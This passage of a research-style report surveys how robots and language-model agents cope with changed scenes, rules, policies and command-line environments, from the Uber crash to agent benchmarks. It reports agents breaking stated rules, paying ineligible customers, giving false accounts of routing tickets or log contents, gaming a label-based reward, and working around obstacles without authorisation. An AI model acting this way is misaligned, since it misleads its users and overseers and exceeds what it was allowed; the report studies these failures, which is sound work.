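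The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to switch off Volvo's collision-avoidance system while the Uber software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The Uber software's wrong predictions led to a death because these other protections had failed or were switched off.

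Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and braked in emergencies without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This result is good evidence about what caused the crash, but weaker evidence about how the car would handle the next unusual object, because the engineers knew exactly which case they were fixing. Keeping the tracking history is probably the most general of the changes, because it lets the system detect that something is moving into the road even without a correct label.

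### How a robot arm learns to grasp

Investigators could trace the failure in Tempe because Uber's system recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes these models as combining image recognition, language processing and action control. If a single network does all of this, there may be no separate label or prediction to inspect.

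Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, often from the web. They then train it on demonstrations in which a person operates the robot by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard robot tasks says a person may demonstrate a single task hundreds of times.

Each recorded moment contains an observation $o$, an instruction $l$ and the action $a$ that the person took. For a robot arm, an action is often seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions more probable, which means minimising:

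$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)\big]$$

In use, the network produces an action or a short series of actions, the robot carries them out, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is low whenever the network's actions match the demonstrations, whatever the reason for the match. Suppose every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot putting a bowl on a plate. The network can then achieve a low loss without using the instruction. If the bowl is always in the same spot, the network can learn a fixed movement to that spot instead of learning to find the bowl. It may have learned from web data what thousands of bowls look like, but training on these demonstrations does little to make its movements depend on that knowledge. The problem is the same as in CoinRun, where running right and getting the coin earned the same reward.

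### What happens when testers change the scene

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where things are, the Object suite varies what the robot must pick up, the Goal suite varies what the robot must do in the same scene, and the Long suite has tasks with more steps. Ordinary tests use scenes very similar to the training demonstrations, so a policy that has memorised its movements can still get a high score.

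*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests models by changing the object, its position, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. It concludes that scores above 90% on the ordinary tasks mostly reflect memorised mappings, rather than an understanding of the instructions or robust ways of acting. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used these tests on a new model, with 20 runs per task and 200 for each combination of suite and change. With 200 runs, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

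*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports results separately for seven kinds of change, which helps to show what the policies may have memorised. The changes are to the arrangement of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot arm's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise (*LoopVLA*, 2026). The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA, an early vision-language-action model, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version.

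| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Starting position of the arm | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performed well when the background changed, but it failed in about two-thirds of the runs in which only the arm's starting position had changed. A policy that finds the bowl and steers towards it should be able to start from a slightly different place. If the policy instead repeats a memorised movement, a hand that starts 10 centimetres too far left ends up 10 centimetres to the left of the bowl.

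Memorisation is one possible explanation for these failures. Another is that a policy trained on demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it to positions that no demonstration included, where it makes larger ones. The results for moved cameras are even harder to interpret. A policy could locate the bowl perfectly in the image and still reach for the wrong place, because the same point in the image now corresponds to a different point on the table.

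The results for reworded instructions also suggest that OpenVLA-OFT often relied on the scene instead of the instruction. It still succeeded in 99.0% of runs in the Object suite, where the visible objects largely identify the task, but in 53.2% in the Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. A high score after rewording can therefore mean either that the model can follow the new wording or that it hardly used the instruction.

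### Which changes newer robots tolerate

Newer models do much better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The model succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones in *LIBERO-Plus*. It succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a changed starting position.

The altered starting positions can't have been too difficult in themselves, since a later model handled nearly all of them. That model also learned the tasks from LIBERO's official demonstrations and had no earlier large-scale training on robots. A network could therefore learn a more robust way of acting from these demonstrations, but they didn't ensure that every network would.

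*RoboSeed* (2026) found a larger adaptation gap for another recent model, ABot-M0. Without extra training, its success rate fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% across 10,030 altered versions. The fall was largest in the Goal suite, at 22 percentage points. According to *RoboSeed*, the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so the figures don't establish why the model failed.

These results suggest that the best current policies tolerate most changes in background, wording and starting position, at least in simulation. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain harder, and *ΔWAM* says that its method does not solve them by itself. *LIBERO-Plus* also provides limited evidence about unfamiliar objects. None of its seven changes replaces the object to be grasped with a new kind of object, so a policy could do well on all of them and still be unable to lift a mug with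 an unusual handle.

Real robots have improved quickly too. The robotics company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The designer interviewed by Scientific American had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch, and attributed the success to training on more demonstrations. This shows how much robots can learn, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle objects for which nobody has recorded a demonstration.

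The strongest recent workplace evidence comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026) introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. At Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the model moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

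The robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer to a new place, but weaker evidence about new objects, because the robot had trained for this task. The companies didn't disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would put it close to 96%.

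In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that transferring skills from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult". The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the model released that month could adapt to a new machine in a few hours. It also reports that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots were slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

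Another approach is to let a general-purpose language model direct the robot. Such a model may well have learned what an X-ray machine is and that its arm can swing, even if the robot has never encountered one. Researchers at Anthropic found that these models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot.

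In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, though it isn't specialised for robots. The overall success rate doesn't show how many of the 39 failures were related to unfamiliar objects. Recognition isn't fully reliable, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy.

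General knowledge also doesn't help if the model applies it too late or the controller can't carry out the right movement. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models are slow to issue commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. A hospital robot directed by such a model might correctly predict that the X-ray machine is about to turn, but still be waiting for its next command when the machine's arm swings across the corridor.

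## Do agents notice when the rules have changed?

A delivery robot could learn of the hospital's new lift policy in three ways. A manager might send it the written policy, which it then only has to read and follow. The robot might get no explanation and have to work out the policy from what happens when it tries each lift. Or the policy might change mid-shift, after the robot has made ten deliveries by the main lift, and the robot then has to suspect that what worked an hour ago no longer does. Language-model agents have failed in all three cases, but for different reasons.

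### Stated rules that contradict habit

A simple way to test whether a model can follow a changed rule is to take a task it does well, change one of the rules and state the new rule in the question. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with GPT-4 and other models of the time, for example by rotating the directions in a spatial task. The models did much worse on these altered tasks, which the paper called counterfactual, though usually better than chance. Separate questions checked whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it had more trouble applying the new rules even when it understood them.

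People also slow down when a familiar task changes, so a lower score doesn't prove that a model is repeating what it has memorised. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts illegal moves to try to avoid this problem. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows them may need longer on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. The models, which included GPT-5, proposed illegal moves far more often as the positions became less familiar. The study has no human baseline of its own, but its result is hard to explain if the models had fully learned the rules.

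In 2025, many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, handled altered rules worse than other models did. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 variants of ten well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci numbers. The altered version makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

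To separate habit from misreading, Jang and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether the opening paragraphs of each attempt reflected the altered condition. They then calculated accuracy over only the attempts whose opening paragraphs did. The table gives their puzzle results for four models that can run with or without reasoning.

| Model | Took in the condition, without → with reasoning | Correct among those attempts, without → with reasoning |
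|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 74% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 80% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 70% → 69% |

Reasoning made the two Qwen models more likely to notice the condition but much less likely to answer correctly after noticing it. It made almost no difference to Gemini, so this failure is not an inevitable result of long reasoning.

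### How a habit can outweigh an instruction

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Suppose that a question about rabbits and months makes the Fibonacci solution 1,000 times as probable as the alternative, because nearly every such question in training had that solution. The word "infertile" is strong evidence against it, and might reduce those odds by a factor of 100. The familiar solution still wins:

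$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} = 10$$

Once the model has written one familiar step, the next familiar step becomes more probable too, and the instruction counts for less.

These numbers are made up, but the account fits what Jang and colleagues measured. For each attempt, they calculated the share of paragraphs that resembled the original problem's solution more than the altered problem's. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, this share grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy changed little until the share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. They didn't establish which part of training produces the habit.

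Assuming a typing error is sometimes reasonable, because most people who type something very close to a famous puzzle probably mean the original. The assumption is much worse for an agent at work, because a new policy usually looks like the old one with a few words changed.

Telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no errors helped only a little. Three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on one set of altered maths problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with margins of error of about 7 points. It scored 75% on the original problems. Cutting its reasoning short was a poor remedy. This raised accuracy on the altered problems to 54% but lowered it on the originals to 31%, because the model needed its long reasoning for ordinary problems.

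Small models show the same weakness. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when questions used contrary-to-fact rules. But none of these results on habit cover the models of late 2026, and stronger models can follow new rules very well. In *Witness* (2026), Opus-5 solved every level of the puzzle games in all 40 runs when testers gave it written rules, though a second model still struggled with them. Those rules were new to the models but didn't necessarily contradict a strong habit.

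### Changed policies at work

Real organisations often keep a new rule among documents that still include the old one. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for customer service. A "builder" agent reads a company's documents and staff chats and uses them to build a second agent, which deals with customers. The company's policies then change over several stages, and the builder has to update the customer-service agent each time without being given a list of changes. Every customer-service agent runs on the same language model, so differences between them come from how the builders made them.

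The simulated airline had more than 10,000 documents. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on tickets involving a changed rule than on tickets involving a completely new one. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had rewritten the policies into notes or a similar compact form. The comparison is useful because new and changed rules both arrive after the first version of the agent, but only a changed rule has an older version that the agent might follow instead. Rewriting the notes removes that older version, whereas the original documents keep both.

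Agents seem to fail more often as outdated versions of the rules pile up. On airline support tickets where the agent had every rule it needed, the success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three once the agent also had six or more outdated versions. Agents also used old rules when a current one was missing. The researchers deleted the clause saying which team handled exports of audit logs, so the right response was to leave that field alone or pass the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note and told the customer they had done so.

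The agent usually had the correct rule, so better search would not fix most of the failures. For example, about nine in ten agents gave money to ineligible customers who politely asked for an exception, even when the rule against it was in the agent's files. Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

Whether agents follow a rule also depends on where it comes from. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, in simulated workplaces. The agents broke rules they found in their surroundings more often than the same rules stated by the user. In most of these violations, the agent had already read the rule and written it down. Agents also broke more rules when their instructions and software pushed them to keep going until the task was finished. An agent might therefore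 be more likely to follow a hospital's lift policy if it is included in each delivery order than if it is posted on a notice in the lobby.

Agents that remember facts about a user can fail in a similar way. Suppose a user mentions selling their car, and a month later asks for help planning a weekend away. The agent may answer correctly if asked whether the user has a car, and still plan a driving holiday. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between retrieving updated facts and acting on them, and the best model tested had an overall accuracy of 55.2%. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) identifies one reason. Checking a draft answer against memory catches false statements, but the holiday plan assumes the user has a car without stating it. Sun and He's method starts from the changes in memory instead of the draft answer, and raised the score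 on the same test from 0.686 to 0.736.

### Rules the agent has to work out

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a small grid world whose rules they only partly explained. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it can see only the five-by-five area around it. The standard map contains only two ready-made fragments, so the agent has to experiment to get a third, for example with "rule tiles" whose behaviour depends on the agent's energy. When the agent's energy is high, a rule tile produces a fragment half the time. When it is low, the tile turns into a hazard if it is next to one.

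The "weather" also shifts every 25 steps, which can make actions less reliable or use more energy, and the agent jumps to another place every 50 steps. After 100 steps its abilities change, so its movements may fail more often. The agent may misread up to a fifth of the squares it sees. It can use energy to look further or to reveal hidden squares. A game not won within about 200 steps ends in failure. The table shows the share of games each model won.

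| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games on any grid. With 50 games per result, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the order of the four better models is uncertain. The models differed more clearly in how they played. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves gathering information and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. Qwen3 used up its energy trying things out and won one of its 150 games.

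These results are good evidence that the models struggled when they faced all these difficulties at once, but weaker evidence about whether they noticed changes. The instructions warned the agent that the world might change, and the game's log recorded some of the shifts. Luck also played a part, because even an agent that understands a rule tile gets a fragment from it only half the time. The researchers tested several difficulties separately, but with only five games per setting. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when it jumped to another place every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore.

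*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a rule change better and used newer models. The agent sees a series of cases described by numbers, such as machine readings, and chooses one of four responses, ranked from weakest to strongest, for each. A hidden rule determines which response is best, and the agent can invent cases to test the rule. Partway through, without telling the agent, the benchmark replaces one of the rule's factors with a different one and reverses the effect of another.

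On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Six of the eight models had learned enough before the rules changed for their scores to have room to fall. Those scores dropped by an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and at the end all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Wang and colleagues also asked each agent to describe the rule once before it changed and again at the end. In 36.3% of the episodes eligible for this comparison, the two descriptions were identical, which suggests the agent either hadn't noticed the change or hadn't worked out what it was. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents had more trouble recognising a change that reversed a familiar factor's effect than one that made a different factor matter.

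When the agents were made to run more tests, their average score fell by 2 points, probably because they chose uninformative tests, though the researchers didn't measure this directly. Letting them keep a record of the cases they had already handled raised the score by 9.4 points. Ordinary agents can often consult such a record, so the main setting was harder in that respect than many real jobs.

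### From sorting cards to choosing tools

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin card-sorting test since the 1940s to study how people respond to rule changes. A person matches cards by the colour, shape or number of their symbols, and hears only whether each match is right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the best strategy as keeping a rule while it works and trying another after an error. Psychologists call continuing to sort by the old rule perseveration.

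Studies have found conflicting results when giving this test directly to language models. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was much less accurate than people and adapted poorly to new rules. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for models that can interpret images.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaced the cards with tools. The agents ran in a harness, the software that gives a language model tools and lets it act in a loop. In the main test, a user repeatedly asks for help arranging a meeting. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time, labelled A, B and C here. All fifteen tools take the same inputs and do the same job, but they have different names. Only one group works at any moment, and tools from the others return a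 bare failure message.

A full run has 90 turns, with one request per turn:

1. Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then group B takes over.
2. After turn 40, the experiment splits into three copies that continue from the same saved state. The working group goes back to A in one copy, stays at B in another and moves to C in the third.
3. After turn 65, the two copies in which the group changed each split again in the same three ways.

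The copies with no change serve as controls. They have the same history as the others, so a difference in behaviour is probably due to the change.

Ye's accuracy measure starts with $s_k$, the share of the agent's calls to these three groups that go to the working one after point $k$ in the schedule. The overall score multiplies the shares:

$$\Phi = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

Suppose the working group changes from A to B, back to A, and then to C. An agent that switches quickly might make 90% of its calls to the right group in each of the three periods after the first change, which gives a score of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An agent that stays with B scores $1 \times 0 \times 0 = 0$. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn scores almost as low, at $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.04$. But it reaches a working tool on every turn, while the agent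 that stays with B does so in only one of the three periods.

Ye therefore also recorded how many turns the agent completed. To complete a turn, the agent had to call at least one working tool, use the necessary supporting tools and avoid forbidden actions, such as sending an email nobody had asked for. The table shows the results after turn 40, when the working group changed to C, which had never worked before. The score $\Phi$ also includes the earlier change from A to B.

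| Model | Score $\Phi$ | Turns without a call to the working group | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 57% | 39% |

DeepSeek had the highest score but completed far fewer turns than GPT-5.5. It tended to pick a group early in a run and stay with it, so its success depended largely on whether that group worked. Across the whole test, DeepSeek called the same set of groups on every turn in half of the periods. MiMo and Gemini did so in 66% of periods. GPT-5.5 did so in only 9%, and usually called the working group along with one or two others.

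Records of individual runs show different failures behind the missed turns. In one run, DeepSeek had used group A from the start and ignored both changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from group A, noted that everything had failed, took a time from a supporting tool and drafted the message. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. In another run, MiMo doubled its calls to groups A and B without trying C. It then misread the broken tools as a sign that nobody was free that morning, and drafted an email asking for other days.

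GPT-5.5's approach is sensible when extra calls only add delay and cost, as with looking up free times. It would be a bad approach with tools that book rooms or make payments, because three successful calls could mean three bookings or payments.

### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently, switch to another group as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models improved only slightly, MiMo from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32.

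Much of GPT-5.5's gain came from obeying the instruction not to mix groups, since mixing them was the main reason its score had been low. With the instruction, the share of turns after the move to group C on which it missed the working group also fell from 18% to zero, which is better evidence of adaptation. DeepSeek's share fell from 36% to zero. Both models could evidently follow the right strategy, but they hadn't adopted it consistently by themselves.

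Vague error messages don't seem to explain this. Ye repeated part of the test with messages saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek hardly changed. That check used only five runs of GPT-5.5 and four of DeepSeek.

The samples are small, with 16 starting runs per model for the main results and eight for the results with the added instruction. But the general pattern appeared again in a second harness, with four runs for each of three models, and Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much like GPT-5.5 after the move to group C.

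The simulated tools are a bigger limitation, because each group either always works or always fails. Real services sometimes fail temporarily. If a working service fails on 10% of calls, a broken one always fails, and the odds that the service is broken start at 1 to 100, then each failure multiplies those odds by 10. They are 1 to 10 after one failure, 1 to 1 after two and 10 to 1 after three. Switching after a single failure is the best policy in Ye's test, but it would often be premature with a real service. Continuing through 25 turns of failures would be a mistake in both cases.

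Agents find it even harder to notice a change when their old way of acting still works, but less well. In *LongBusBench* (2026), agents control simulated buses. After an hour, conditions change without notice for four hours, then return to what they were. During those four hours, the agent's stored plan is at least 10% worse than the best alternative, but nothing reports an error. One agent took 3.75 hours to abandon the plan, when the new conditions were almost over. An agent with a different memory system, MEMBus, took 2.47 hours. When the old conditions returned, MEMBus went back to the original plan in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for the other agent. Deleting an old rule as soon as a new one replaces it therefore has a drawback, because the old conditions may return. For example, if the hospital reserves the main lift for beds only during the day, a robot that has deleted the old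 rule will keep waiting for the service lift at night, when it could use the main one.

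## What do software agents do when their working environment changes?

Many language-model agents now work at a computer's command line, where they type a command, read the output and decide what to type next. They rely on files, tools and permissions that can change at any time, for example when somebody installs an update. When a change interferes with their task, some agents give up or repeat what they were doing. Others work around it in ways nobody authorised.

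An agent can usually do a command-line job in many ways, so a change that stops one agent may not affect another. Singh and colleagues therefore tailor each change to a strategy that has already worked.

### Breaking a successful strategy

Suppose an agent summarises the hospital robots' delivery records and saves the summary in a folder called /workspace, assuming it can write there. As in Singh and colleagues' earlier example, a tester then makes the folder read-only and restarts the task with the same instructions. The old commands fail, but the agent can still finish the job, for instance by restoring write access first.

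Singh and colleagues automated this process in a program called AGNI, which uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These may concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how the system will respond.
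3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. It then builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution for it.
4. AGNI runs the old and new reference solutions in the altered environment. It keeps the change only if the old one fails and the new one succeeds.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show a response to the change, and none may cheat, for example by faking the output.

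The instructions and the standard for success stay the same throughout. The fourth step is the most important because it shows both that the change matters and that the task is still solvable.

The final test set has 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from the Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 collections. An automated judge rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility, where 4 means a recognisable change in a real system.

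AGNI selects changes because they break a known strategy, so its results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary software update would stop an agent. The selection may also overstate GPT-5.5's ability, since it solved every altered task at least once. But the other models usually encountered the changes too. Across the models and collections, agents used the altered part of the system in at least 90.7% of runs.

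### How much the agents lost

Singh and colleagues compare three success rates. $P_{\text{base}}$ is the rate on the original tasks and $P_{\text{novel}}$ the rate on the altered ones. $P_{\text{disc}}$ is the rate on the altered tasks when the instructions state what has changed, without saying what to do about it. From these they calculate the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction:

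$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}} \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

Suppose an agent completes 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 81% of the altered ones when told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21 points, so telling it about the change recovers 21/30, or 70%, of the loss. The other 9 points remain lost even when the agent is told what has changed.

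The table shows the results on the 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, with five attempts per model at each task.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
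| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

Every model also did worse on the altered tasks in the other two collections. The average fell 26.0 points to 37.6% on TB-Lite and 16.5 points to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.

A high score on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on those tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both after the environment changed.

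### Noticing is not enough

Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. But the records of their runs suggest that missing the change was not the main reason they failed.

Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to mark how far each run got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something unexpected had happened at similar rates, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Disclosure probably helps so much because it gives the agent the diagnosis as well as the warning.

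A revision counts only if it overcomes the obstacle, so Grok-4.20's 47.1% leaves out runs in which it tried something new that didn't work. Grok-4.20 also ran without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the settings.

The agents that adapted less well often repeated themselves. Grok-4.20 retried a failed approach, or a trivial variation on it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Changing approach without knowing the cause wasn't much better. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of the tasks when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, but only 20% when it revised without one. Some changes are easier both to diagnose and to overcome, so diagnosis may not explain the whole difference.

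The hardest changes to catch are probably those that produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and then reported that the logs contained none of the words.

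These are single runs, and GPT-5.5 adapted better on average. But they show that when a tool fails silently, the agent has to ask whether the result is plausible and then find another way to check it.

### Do more reasoning and more training help?

Developers can usually set how much a model reasons before it acts, and more reasoning often helps, but not always. For GPT-5.4-mini, moving from low to high effort raised success on the altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and cut the adaptation gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, though its gap fell only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and its success on altered tasks dropped from 74.7% to 70.8% at high effort.

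Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and tested it on pairs from Endless Terminals that it hadn't trained on. Their main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They also tried ECHO, which adds training to predict what the terminal will print. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the success rate on original tasks.

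| Further training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 0.38 |
| Half ordinary, half altered versions of other tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 0.49 |
| Half ordinary, half altered versions of the same tasks, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 0.49 |
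| As above, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training with GRPO widened the gap because success rose much faster on the original tasks than on the altered ones. But the ratio stayed at 0.20, so the agent improved proportionally on both and became neither more rigid nor better at adapting. With ECHO, the ratio nearly doubled, although the gap was also wider than before training. Predicting the terminal's output may have taught the agent how its environment works, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

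Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones more than doubled the agent's success on altered tasks and barely reduced its success on the original ones. The agent did even better when it had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

Rewarding the labels themselves was much less successful. One scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after it had labelled an action as diagnosis or revision. The agent then used one of these labels after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and on patterns in the commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right. The agent seems to have learned to look as if it was diagnosing problems.

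The training gains carried over weakly to other work. On TB-Lite, success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with training on paired original and altered tasks. The agent succeeded more often on new tasks from the collection it had trained on, where the same program as in training generated the changes. All the training took place before the agent started work, and training is only one way to restore performance after a change.

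Singh and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited kind of adaptation. Each altered task contains one change and gives the agent at most 32 turns, so the results don't show how agents cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. Using a language model to build the tasks and judge the runs may also have introduced biases. The success rates are already dated, because the version of GPT-5.5 they tested is from April 2026 and stronger models have appeared since, but the method can produce new tests for newer models.

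### Useful discoveries that agents ignore

A change can also help an agent that takes advantage of it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by putting the complete answer to a task where the agent was likely to come across it. For programming and command-line tasks, they left a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and other everyday apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it returned the complete solution.

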